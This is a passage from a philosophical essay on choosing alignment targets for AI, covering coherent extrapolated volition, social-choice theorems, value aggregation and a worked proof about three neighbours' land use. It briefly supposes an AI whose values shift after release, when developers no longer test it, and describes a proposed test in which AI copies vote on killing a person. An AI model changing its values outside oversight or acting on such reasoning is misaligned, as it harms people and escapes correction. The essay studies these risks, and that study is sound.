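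They doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the argument. Its premises occur throughout biology and philosophy, and removing them all would probably damage the AI's ability to reason about other things. An AI that noticed the gap might also infer that someone had hidden the argument because it was a good one. If it first encountered the argument after release, its values could change when its developers were no longer testing it.

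Training an AI to respond to debunking arguments has its own dangers. If it accepted all of them, it would soon lose the values its developers wanted it to have. To teach it which ones to accept, the developers would need examples of correct responses, but philosophers disagree about which responses are correct. The AI might also take the wrong lesson from a good example. Many people think we favour our own species partly out of a tribal instinct, and that this is a reason to take the interests of animals more seriously. An AI that learned to distrust the tribal instinct might also dismiss the importance of friends and family.

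Dale and Saad prefer an AI that changes its values too little to one that changes them too much. People may be able to correct an AI that wrongly ignores a debunking argument, but a powerful AI that wrongly accepts one may do permanent damage. They therefore suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. As a test, they imagine developers training three copies of the language model GPT-4, one to reason as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist, who thinks that duties can matter more than results, and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The three would see invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad has no basis in moral facts. They would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. A single refusal would be enough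 to prevent the killing.

Dale and Saad describe this test but don't report having run it. Three copies of one model may also think more alike than their roles suggest, so the same bad argument could persuade them all. And a parliament that does nothing when its members disagree is safe only where doing nothing is safe. Dale and Saad note that this isn't the case for a car on a motorway.

### What nearly every society praises

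Someone who distrusts individual desires might look instead for values that people everywhere share. The anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for them in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They start from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predict that people everywhere will consider seven kinds of behaviour good:

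- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting what others already possess

To test this, they searched more than 600,000 words from over 600 sources describing ethics in 60 societies, looking for passages that presented one of these behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, 961 of them positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where one source described stealing openly from others as admirable because it showed dominance. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world.

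Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the test in *Moral universals* (2024). They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values and had a computer count them in accounts of morality from 196 more societies. Again they found most of the values in most societies, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food, so the pattern wasn't peculiar to the original 60 societies. The check is only partly independent, because Curry worked on both studies and both used the same ethnographic archive. Word counts are also cruder evidence than a reader's judgement of what a passage means. Both studies rely on what ethnographers wrote down, so we learn more about the morals a society professed than about private disagreement with them.

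The results are still good evidence that human values have a common core, at least if we define human values as considered principles. They are weaker evidence of how people rank these values. Two societies may both praise loyalty to relatives and respect for property, but disagree about whether a man should steal to feed his brother. Whether people would agree on more if they knew more and thought longer is a separate question, which matters for choosing a target.

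Agreement also doesn't show that the common core is good. Many societies once accepted slavery, and slavery would have been no better if all of them had. If a single cause explains why people agree, their number adds little to the evidence. If a hundred people believe that baobabs are native to Australia because they all swallowed the same pill, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's belief. Curry and his colleagues explain the seven values by their usefulness for cooperation, so someone who accepts their explanation can't also treat the agreement as sixty independent discoveries of what is good.

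People often cooperate in order to fight other people, which weakens another argument, that the seven values are good because cooperation is. Soldiers who help their group, show courage and defer to their superiors make a more effective army, whether or not its cause is just. Suppose each of two villages can raid the other, and a raid gains the attackers 100 and costs the victims 150. If both raid, each loses 50. Each village may sincerely praise its raiders for their courage and loyalty, but the more courageous and loyal the raiders are, the more certain it is that both villages will end up worse off.

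Warfare may help explain why people are so cooperative. In a computer model from 2007, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles found that neither generosity towards one's own group nor hostility towards outsiders was likely to spread alone, but that the two could evolve together because groups with both tended to win conflicts. A model can show only that this could have happened, but it gives us a reason to ask whom each shared value leads people to help and whom it leads them to harm. Returning favours and respecting possessions probably do good nearly everywhere if people extend them to outsiders. That judgement rests on what happens when people follow these rules, which we would have to check even if every society praised them.

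### A modest case for overlap

The best case for overlap rests on things that people want and that are also good for them on all the main theories of welfare, so it doesn't need to derive what is good from what people want. Nearly everyone wants to live and to avoid agony, as we can see from what they do, say, long for and believe right. For most people, both are good on every main theory. On hedonism, agony is bad in itself and more life is good if it is happy. On desire theories, living and avoiding agony are good because people want them, and most would still want them if they were better informed. On objective-list theories, goods such as knowledge and love matter in themselves, and people have to be alive to have them, while agony makes both much harder.

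The argument is only that these things are good for most people, because there are exceptions. For example, a patient with an incurable illness may want to die because she can't both go on living and avoid agony, and on some theories she is right.

The agreement still holds when we combine many people's welfare, as long as we compare outcomes that contain the same people. Suppose two outcomes differ only in that a million people are in agony in one of them. The outcome with the agony has lower total and average welfare, is worse if we give priority to the worse off, and fails every minimum level of welfare that the other fails. The same is true if the million people instead die early and lose years that would have been worth living. So for some pairs of outcomes, what nearly everyone wants is also better for humanity by every standard we have considered.

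This argument doesn't answer Street's challenge, because all of these standards could be mistaken if value is independent of our attitudes. Like Enoch's argument, it assumes that survival is usually good, but here the assumption is explicit, and few people who disagree about welfare would reject it.

It also leaves most comparisons open. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post, observes that our evolved moral intuitions give clear answers to some questions, such as whether an AI should kill everyone, but rank only some outcomes and therefore fit a great many utility functions. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara have the following value functions:

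| Outcome | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives without agony | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone lives, but a million people are in agony | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone dies painlessly tomorrow | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Anna, Ben and Clara all want people to live and to avoid agony, and all three rank the same outcome highest. Suppose an agent can either accept the agony of the million people or take a gamble with an even chance of saving them and an even chance of killing everyone. Under Anna's function, the gamble is worth 50 and accepting the agony is worth 90, so the agent leaves the million people in agony. Under Ben's function, the gamble is worth 50 and accepting the agony is worth 10, and under Clara's the values are 75 and 0, so in both cases the agent takes the gamble.

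If the agent could choose only between the outcome at the top of the table and one of the others, all three functions would lead it to the better outcome by every standard on our list. Human and human-friendly values therefore overlap for this small set of outcomes. But a function can get these comparisons right and others disastrously wrong, so this doesn't show that any function is both human and human-friendly across everything a powerful agent could bring about. Having the agent pursue only the two wishes that nearly everyone shares wouldn't solve the problem, because it could satisfy both by keeping all eight billion of us alive and permanently unconscious.

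## Choosing a target from many people's values

The wishes that nearly everyone shares are too few to make a safe target. A better target has to include more of what people want, but people often misjudge what would satisfy them, and they disagree with each other. Idealisation deals with the misjudgements by replacing what a person wants now with what she would want if she knew more or had reflected for longer. Aggregation deals with the disagreements by combining many people's values into one ranking. Either operation can move a target closer to the friendly region or further from it.

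### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal uses both. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. In fact it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to have box B, and he wants a powerful AI to act on the volition of humankind. In outline, the AI would do four things:

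1. Model the mind of every living person.
2. Work out what each of them would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wishes she were, and had grown up further together with everyone else.
3. Find the wishes on which these improved people strongly agree, and act on them.
4. Ask whether they would prefer a different procedure, and if so, replace itself with that one.

The second step does more than correct facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. This result depends on Fred's hope, since the same procedure might leave his hatred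 in place if he were proud of it.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to be more cautious when a person's future wishes are hard to predict, contradict each other, or would make no sense to her present self. He also wants it to listen to "no" more readily than to "yes". If our distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely.

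Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains what an AI should do where people disagree. If nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips but people would still differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. If the AI found no agreement even about paperclips, its programmers had probably defined volition badly. They could try another definition, but the article warns against trying a dozen, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden.

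CEV is attractive because it doesn't lock in the programmers' own opinions. Ancient Greeks who built a superintelligence might have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle, and our own favourite principles may look no better to our descendants. People with different values might also agree on the procedure before anyone knows its results. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. The comparison is imperfect because an electron's mass doesn't depend on what physicists think, whereas two people's extrapolated wishes may differ, as Arbital accepts.

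CEV's results would count as human values only if we define human values to include wishes that people don't have yet and that many people would have to reach together. Whether the results would be good for humanity depends on what people would come to want. Yudkowsky thinks extrapolation would bring out the best in human nature, but adds, "I'm not sure about this part."

### Asking for what is right instead

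In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right and letting it use its greater intelligence to find out what that is. The AI would then not serve people's wishes when those are bad. But if there are no moral truths, the instruction may mean nothing, and if there are some, we may not like what they require. For example, if the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure, the AI might turn everything it could reach, including us, into whatever material feels the most pleasure. Bostrom suggests that we might prefer to keep one galaxy for ourselves and let the AI convert the other hundred billion or so. That would lose almost none of the pleasure, but an AI that had to do the best thing couldn't agree to lose any.

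So a target can be morally right, by some theories, and still be terrible for humanity. Bostrom's other alternative requires only that the AI's actions be morally permissible. Among the permissible actions, the AI would choose the one that best fits humanity's CEV, and it would shut down if permissibility turned out to have no clear meaning. This would rule out a cruel result that people might want even after reflection, if morality forbids it. It would also leave us our galaxy unless morality required us to give it up. But it needs a workable account of moral permissibility in addition to everything CEV needs.

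### Which improved self?

Informed-desire theories of welfare also rely on a better-informed version of a person, and philosophers had found problems with this idea before Yudkowsky wrote. To judge which of two lives she would prefer, the better-informed person seems to need to know what living each one is like. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) gives the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives her society offers. Someone who has already worked as a banker in New York can't experience the Amish person's life as it is, because not knowing about the alternatives is part of that life. We might imagine wiping her memory before each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but it is unclear whether one mind could then hold them all and compare the lives fairly.

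Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that how someone responds to information depends on her character, which living through so many lives would change. It is then unclear why the changed person should have authority over the original. The changed person may not even wish the original well. Sobel points out that she might see her earlier life as we see life after severe brain damage, and think it not worth continuing.

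Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, reply that CEV can be a way of finding out what is good for someone without being a theory of what her good consists in. If so, CEV doesn't need a single adviser who knows everything. Many versions of a person, each with part of the information, could bargain or vote; one might have lived among the Amish and another in New York. No single adviser would then have to combine the experiences of incompatible lives, but someone must still decide which versions take part and how much each counts. Combining one person's values therefore raises some of the same problems as combining many people's.

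Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, doubts that there is one correct way to idealise a person. Suppose Clara could spend a thousand years thinking, either alone in a library or with friends who argue with her. The first Clara might come to want humanity to leave the stars untouched, and the second might want us to settle them. Neither would necessarily have made a mistake. Carlsmith thinks that nothing beyond our own attitudes determines which procedure is right, so at some point we have to choose.

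Yudkowsky would ask Clara how she wants to be extrapolated. But today's Clara may have no opinion, and each of the later Claras may approve of the way she was formed. He accepts that different starting definitions may end in different final ones, each stable when judged by its own standards, though he also thinks they may all lead to much the same result. Under a more cautious rule, the AI would act only where every reasonable idealisation agrees. It would leave the stars as they are until people had decided, which in practice favours the first Clara.

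In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Wei Dai draws on Will Storr's book *The Status Game* to suggest that when most people take moral positions, they are largely competing for standing in their group rather than trying to discover their true values. Such competition has often led whole societies to adopt cruel norms, and more time and intelligence might only make people better at it. If villagers earn respect by denouncing witches, smarter villagers may find more effective ways to denounce them. Learning that there are no witches would end that practice, but the villagers could start denouncing people for their opinions instead, and no fact would stop them from doing that.

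Yudkowsky's partial answer is that people grow up together in his extrapolation, so it includes the social pressures that make them kinder. People might also decide that some pressures aren't worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. But this answer works only if people who want status would also, on reflection, prefer not to let it shape their values. Some certainly would, but whether most would is an unanswered empirical question.

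Roger Dearnaley's forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes an alternative to CEV. He doubts that anyone can tell whether extrapolation converges or, if it does, whether it would lead to only one result. He would start from what biology can explain about why people value what they do. Evolution also suggests that our values are likely to mislead us in conditions very different from those in which they evolved. We crave sugar, for example, and can now eat enough of it to become ill. Dearnaley argues that an AI is a tool, like a beaver's dam, and should serve the people who made it.

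One advantage of this approach is that scientists can test claims about what people value. It is less clear that evolution identifies the right mistakes. If an error is a desire that no longer helps people to leave descendants, wanting children's company but using contraception looks like an error, and few people who use contraception would agree. Dearnaley says that he is describing human moral judgements, not defending them. His theory might help us to locate the human region, but we would still need another argument to show that anything in it is friendly.

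### Combining rankings

Suppose that idealisation has worked and we know exactly what each person wants. We still have to combine the results. Anna, Ben and Clara can build a library, a park or a clinic:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Ben | Park | Clinic | Library |
| Clara | Clinic | Library | Park |

Suppose three people are choosing whether to build a library, a park or a clinic. Two of them prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the library. Whichever they build, a majority would have preferred one of the other options.

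The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. He considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. He also required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must place it higher, and that the order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

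CEV doesn't have to meet all of them. It leaves some questions unranked, as with the pizzas, and idealised people might never disagree in the way that produces a cycle. Arrow's rules also use only the order of people's preferences. If we could compare how strongly Anna and Ben care, we could give more weight to whoever cares more. But, as we saw earlier, we can't make that comparison from the numbers in their value functions.

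Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), concerns personal freedom. Two men, whom he calls Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd reads it. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it. If each man decides whether he reads it, Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, and nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so each of the three outcomes is worse than another.

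Sen proved that no rule for collective choice can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over even one personal choice each. In his example of two men and a book, the conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. An AI that protects people's control over their own lives will therefore sometimes have to refuse what everybody wants.

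### Adding up value functions

John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that people choose between risky options as expected utility theory requires, that society should do the same, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. He also assumed that society should be indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Together, these assumptions imply that society's value function is a weighted sum of the individual ones. If society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, the weights can't all be zero or reverse people's preferences.

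The argument counts against rules that give priority to the worse off. Suppose that, by their own value functions, a gamble has an even chance of leaving everyone at 0 or at 100, and a safe plan leaves everyone at 40. Everyone prefers the gamble, which is worth 50 to each of them. But a rule that adds up the square roots of these values ranks the safe plan higher, because it gives that plan 6.3 per person and the gamble an average of 5. Defenders of priority can reply that these values measure how people choose under risk, not how well their lives go.

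Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumption about society in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and Anna and Ben need it equally. Adding up their values gives the same total whether we give the dose to Anna or toss a coin, but tossing a coin seems fairer. The theorem also does not determine the weights. Equal weights mean little until we have put everyone's numbers on a common scale, which Harsanyi thought we could do by imagining ourselves in other people's positions with their tastes. The sum may also be a value function that nobody holds, in which case we can call it human only if our definition also includes combinations of people's values.

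In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He argued that utilitarians care about people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards a sadist doesn't commit us to helping him hurt someone. The sadist's other preferences still count. This exclusion is a moral judgement about which human values should be served, so anyone who adopts it has already used a standard of what is good in building the target. It also requires a way of recognising malice, which is difficult.

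### Tests that assume perfect knowledge

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* tests several rules for combining values by supposing that an AI knows perfectly what everyone wants and follows its rule without error, so any disaster that results must come from the rule.

He begins with rules that always choose an option if it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly pleasant if the other 49% suffered as much as possible. Their preferred option would win every vote, so an AI following such a rule would carry it out. In ordinary politics such a majority would hesitate to persecute half the country, because they would risk a civil war over something they barely care about, but a powerful AI on their side would remove that risk.

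Weighing how strongly people feel should protect the 49%, and CEV was meant to do this. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. In the same essay, however, he had second thoughts about building this weighting into the AI's starting rules, because people who have to compromise about everything can hardly agree to stop compromising. Weighing preferences by strength also requires a common scale, which value functions lack.

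One proposal is to rescale each person's numbers so that everyone's have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Cederborg imagines that Bob wants exactly one of N options and regards the rest as equally worthless. If Bob gives his favourite 1 and the others 0, his variance is about 1/N, so raising it to 1 means multiplying his numbers by about √N. An ordinary person who gives 1 to the half of the options she considers good and 0 to the half she considers bad has a variance of ¼, so we multiply her numbers by only 2.

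With 10²² options, Bob's favourite scores about 10¹¹ more than any other option on his scale. If all eight billion other people hate it and love some alternative, their objections add up to 2 × 8 billion, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰. Bob's preference outweighs theirs by a factor of about six, whatever he wants. The figure of 10²² is illustrative, but Cederborg argues that a powerful AI could build a vast range of successors that differ only in details, and Bob might insist on one exact design.

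If Bob were less particular and would accept any of a million designs, his weight would fall to about 10⁸ and the others would easily outvote him. He would also lose if we set everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1, because no one's preference between two options could then count for more than 1. This scale would stop the 51% too, if persecution raised each of their scores by only, say, 0.01 and lowered each victim's by nearly 1. But it gives full weight to people who hardly mind which option we choose, and it wouldn't protect the victims if persecution were what the majority wanted most. The test therefore counts against equal variance, and against choosing any scale just because it sounds fair, but not against every method that adds up people's scores.

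### Rewards for threatening harm

Bostrom suggested a parliament for a single person who can't decide between moral theories. Delegates for each theory bargain over what she should do. They bargain as if the choice would be made by a lottery in which each option's chance is proportional to its votes, so even a small group of delegates has something to offer. In the parliamentary version of CEV, the delegates represent people. If they fail to agree, each delegate expects that a randomly chosen person might get to decide what happens to the whole world.

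This would deter the 51%, who would give up a mild pleasure to avoid a 49% chance of losing everything to the people they had threatened to torment. According to Arbital, it would also help people who care about animals, because a few vegans could use their influence on the question that matters most to them, and most people wouldn't care enough to resist.

Cederborg points out that a few people who want to hurt others gain influence in the same way. Suppose that one person in 100 sincerely wants everyone else to suffer, and that granting his wish would make each of them worse off by 1,000 units. If bargaining fails, he has a 1% chance of getting his wish, so each of the others faces an expected loss of 10 units and will accept any deal in which she loses less than that. If he wanted to do only a tenth as much harm, he could extract only a tenth as much from them, and a kind person would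 have no comparable bargaining power.

People who want to hurt others can gain enormously from such a fallback. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agrees with Cederborg and supposes that 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, which would be 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the fallback gives everybody else a 99% chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −100, its expected value to them is −0.01. They would do slightly better to let the 1% take the entire future and leave them with nothing, worth 0. Yudkowsky says this is more than enough reason not to use the fallback.

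The result depends on how many hostile people there are and how much harm an AI could do for them. If only one person in a million were hostile, the hostile people would have to threaten a loss of ten million to extract the same 10. Reflection might also change their minds, as it would lead Yudkowsky's Fred to give up his hatred. But Cederborg notes that many people have sincerely believed that heretics deserve eternal torment, and a very powerful AI could probably inflict losses far greater than ten million.

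Cederborg and Chi explain in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* why the flaw was easy to miss. Few people who are torn between moral theories give any credence to a theory whose goal is to hurt the other theories, so the rule does no damage in the setting Bostrom proposed it for. But among billions of people, some will want to hurt others. Abandoning the lottery doesn't solve the problem, because any solid majority in the parliament could then do as it likes again.

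### Changes that harm nobody

We could instead forbid the delegates to consider anything that makes someone worse off than she would be without the AI. Nobody could then threaten others with hell. A commenter on Cederborg's essay illustrates the idea with nine heretics and one fanatic sharing twenty cakes. They all want cake, but the fanatic minds every cake a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. If he receives eleven cakes and each heretic receives one, the division is unfair but leaves nobody worse off, since he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1.

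It works because enough cakes would win the fanatic over. Cederborg imagines another fanatic who thinks that any AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and that a world run by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world not run by an AI. No number of cakes would change his mind. If even one heretic refuses punishment, whatever the AI does makes one of the two worse off, so no option is left. Even doing nothing may fail, because the fanatic objects to the AI's neglect.

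The commenter proposed measuring harm against a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that doing nothing would always be allowed. But Cederborg thinks other people would still veto every improvement, which would leave the AI useless. People could cast these vetoes without hating anyone. He describes two admirers of ancient Egypt who each want the AI to rebuild a temple from the same stones. One wants the older temple, and the other wants the newer temple that later builders made from it. Either wish would be easy to grant alone, but each admirer would rather lose the stones in an accident than see the AI build the other temple.

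The commenter put the chance that such people would block every possible improvement at about 20%, reasoning that reflection might soften their views or the delegates might find a way around them. Cederborg's argument needs only one inflexible person on each side, which seems very likely among eight billion people if their views survive reflection. Economists who call a reform harmless ignore anyone who would be sorry to see heretics better off, but an AI that gave every person a veto couldn't ignore them.

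The commenter also suggested, as Harsanyi did, removing hostile preferences before bargaining starts. Cederborg replies with the case of George, who has no wish for heretics to suffer as such but thinks the universe would be tidier if they all received a certain treatment, which they would find horrible. A filter for malicious preferences would miss George's, while a filter for preferences that harm others would remove his but also the preference to imprison murderers.

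### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg criticizes all these rules for letting an AI adopt preferences about a person, whom he calls Steve, while giving Steve almost no influence over which ones. Once a powerful AI has the goal of hurting Steve, he can do little to protect himself, so the protection has to come when the AI acquires its goals. Cederborg therefore proposes that everyone should have a meaningful say over the preferences an AI adopts about them. One simple version would ignore a preference about Steve unless it expressed concern for his well-being or he agreed that it should count.

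Cederborg's proposal means giving up the idea that the AI does what the group wants. Suppose that Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, but everybody else wants him to stop liking it. They care as much as he does, and nobody has any views about rights or autonomy. An AI that served the group would alter Dave's mind, while one that followed the proposal would leave him alone. Cederborg thinks little is lost by this, because a group has no will until somebody decides how to settle its disagreements. What is good for the group also may not be good for its members, just as uploading may be good for a man who wants it but not for his cells.

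The proposal would block the worst threats in the parliament, because hardly anyone would agree to let other people's wishes for her torment count. Deciding whom a preference is about is harder. A colleague's wish for quiet seems to be about Dave if she says "I want Dave to be quiet", but about herself if she says "I want to work in silence". An AI would have to look past the wording and decide how much of the shared office each of them controls. Sen's paradox also applies. If the AI ignored what Prude and Lewd each want the other to read, it would give Lewd the book, although both would rather Prude had it.

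The proposal also wouldn't protect Steve from indifference. People who want the copper under his house may have no preferences about him. Cederborg accepts this, since he claims only that a say of this kind is necessary for safety, not sufficient. Even that claim seems too strong. Most people would be sorry to see a stranger suffer, so Steve has some reason to expect help from an AI that learned from everyone, even if his own wishes hardly affect it. But the tests do show that he can't rely on this goodwill until someone has checked how much power the rule gives to the few who don't share it. Babies, animals and people not yet born would need someone else to exercise their say for them.

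Several readers object that Cederborg is analysing the wrong targets. Seth Herd argues that developers will first build AIs that follow instructions, because these are easier to build and because developers would rather serve their own goals than everyone's. He would therefore study the flaws of instruction-following first. Developers have tried much simpler ways of combining real participants' values, but nobody is close to running CEV. Arbital itself advises against CEV as a first project and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks.

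Cederborg answers that an obedient AI doesn't settle what people will ask it to build next. Cederborg and Chi imagine a coalition of rival governments that controls such an AI and uses it to stop every competing project. The coalition could in principle take centuries to choose a target, but if one member expects to lose an election, the others may launch whichever proposal looks best then, for fear of never agreeing again. Asking the AI to choose wouldn't avoid the problem, because it can't work out "what we want" until someone has told it how to treat people who disagree about how to settle disagreements.

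## Proving that a target lies in the overlap

Suppose a group has chosen a target, and one member says she can prove that it is both human and human-friendly. Her proof will combine things she has defined, things she has found out about the world, things she judges to be good, and things she has calculated. We can't check it until she tells us which is which. A complete proof needs all of these:

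| What the proof needs | Kind |
|---|---|
| A definition of the human region, fixed in advance | Definition |
| Evidence of where that region lies | Empirical finding |
| A standard of what is good for humanity | Moral judgement |
| A target stated in the same terms as both regions | Definition |
| A prediction of what pursuing the target would bring about | Empirical finding |
| Evidence that the other premises will still hold as people's values change | Empirical finding |
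| The step from these premises to the conclusion | Mathematics |

### What the premises have to do

She has to define the human region before she picks a target, or she could draw the region around a target she already likes. Großmann has a similar worry about what developers "intended". If nobody wrote the intention down, people can call almost any harm unintended afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2000. This would have been fine by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later caused a disaster, someone who judged only by results would have to say the system had been misaligned all along. Using two separate tests avoids this, because the invention could have been just what people wanted in 2000 and still have turned out badly for humanity.

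The evidence has to show what the people in question want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't show this, so a proof also has to state its assumptions about how people make mistakes. The standard of what is good is a moral judgement, and parts of the definition of human values may rest on moral judgements too, such as whose wants count and how much.

We can compare the target with the two regions only if it is expressed in the same terms as both. If an AI system scores camera images and the functions in both regions score people's lives, someone must first specify which images correspond to which lives.

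The prediction can fail because of a fact that nobody knows, or that doesn't exist yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. Given everything we know today, this may be harmless. But if a new germ turned out to rely on closely related binding, the same skill could help someone do harm. A prediction about one system may also fail for a group of systems. Großmann cites an experiment in which groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria, although developers had trained the underlying models to follow the same written principles.

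*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper on proving that AI systems are safe, describes a family of approaches whose proofs have a similar structure. Each guarantee has three components: a model of how the world works, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model. These correspond to our prediction, our standard and our mathematics. The model needn't describe everything, but it should include every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. The verifier can't check whether the model is accurate or whether the specification describes anything good.

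### Three people and three outcomes

We can write out a whole proof when there are few enough people and outcomes. Ann, Ben and Cal live around an empty plot of land, where an agent will build a late-night bar (x), a swimming pool (y) or a silent garden (z). The table shows how much each person wants each outcome and how well they would fare in it.

| | Want for x | Want for y | Want for z | Welfare in x | Welfare in y | Welfare in z |
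|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 10 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Cal | 0 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Ann wants the bar as much as Ben does, but she would drink too much there. Cal wouldn't be able to sleep.

We define the human region as the set of all weighted sums of people's wants in which the weights add up to 1 and each person's weight is at least 0.2. We call a value function friendly if every outcome it ranks highest gives everyone a welfare of at least 5. By this standard, the pool and the garden are acceptable, but the bar is not.

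Let c be Cal's weight. Ann and Ben want the same things, so it makes no difference how they share the remaining 1 − c. The outcomes then score:

- x: 10(1 − c)
- y: 6(1 − c) + 6c = 6
- z: 10c

Cal's weight can't be below 0.2, and it can't be above 0.6 because Ann and Ben need 0.2 each. Here are five possible targets:

| Cal's weight | x | y | z | Ranked top | Human? | Friendly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
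| 1/3 | 6.7 | 6 | 3.3 | Bar | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | Bar and pool | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Pool | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Pool and garden | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | 3 | 6 | 7 | Garden | No | Yes |

Equal weights lead to the bar, so that target is human but not friendly. A target that ranks the garden alone on top is friendly but not human, because the garden beats the pool only if Cal's weight, c, is above 0.6. The pool beats the bar only if 10(1 − c) is less than 6, so c must be above 0.4. The overlap therefore consists of the targets that give Cal a weight above 0.4 and up to 0.6. A target that gives him 0.5 is one of them, which completes the proof.

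The two ends of this range differ because of ties. At 0.4 the agent might build either the bar or the pool, and the bar is unacceptable. At 0.6 it might build either the pool or the garden, and both are acceptable.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) treats ties similarly. It counts a robot as exactly aligned with a person, in a given environment, if every plan that is best by the robot's values is also best by hers. A robot that is indifferent between her best plan and a worse one fails. Excluding such cases makes it possible to construct a region of value functions that are provably aligned with hers, much like our range from 0.4 to 0.6. But the standard is the person's own values, so the proof doesn't show that the robot's plans are good for her or anyone else.

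### Changing one premise at a time

The calculation about Ann, Ben and Cal is correct, but it doesn't take much to overturn its conclusion.

Suppose we double Ben's numbers, so that he wants the bar at 20, the pool at 12 and the garden at 0. As we saw earlier, this change of scale doesn't affect what Ben would choose, but it does change the totals. If Ann and Ben share the remaining weight equally, the bar now scores 15(1 − c) and the pool scores 9 − 3c, so the pool wins only if Cal's weight is above 0.5. Under a target that gives Cal 0.45, the pool used to win by 6 to 5.5, but now the bar wins by 8.25 to 7.65, although nobody's wants or welfare have changed. So the proof also needs a common scale for different people's wants.

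Suppose we return to the original numbers but learn that Ann is allergic to chlorine, so her welfare with the pool would be 4. Only the garden is now acceptable, but no human target ranks it alone at the top. The target that gives Cal 0.6 ranks it equal with the pool. So this one medical fact is enough to make the overlap empty.

Someone who judges by total welfare would disagree. The pool's total is still 18, against 16 for the garden and 13 for the bar, so by her standard the targets that give Cal a weight of more than 0.4 and less than 0.6 still choose the best outcome. Someone else might lower the minimum weight from 0.2 to 0.19. Cal's weight could then reach 0.62, and the garden would beat the pool by 6.2 to 6, so the overlap would no longer be empty. There may be good reasons for a minimum of 0.19, but we should be suspicious of anyone who offers them only after the proof has failed.

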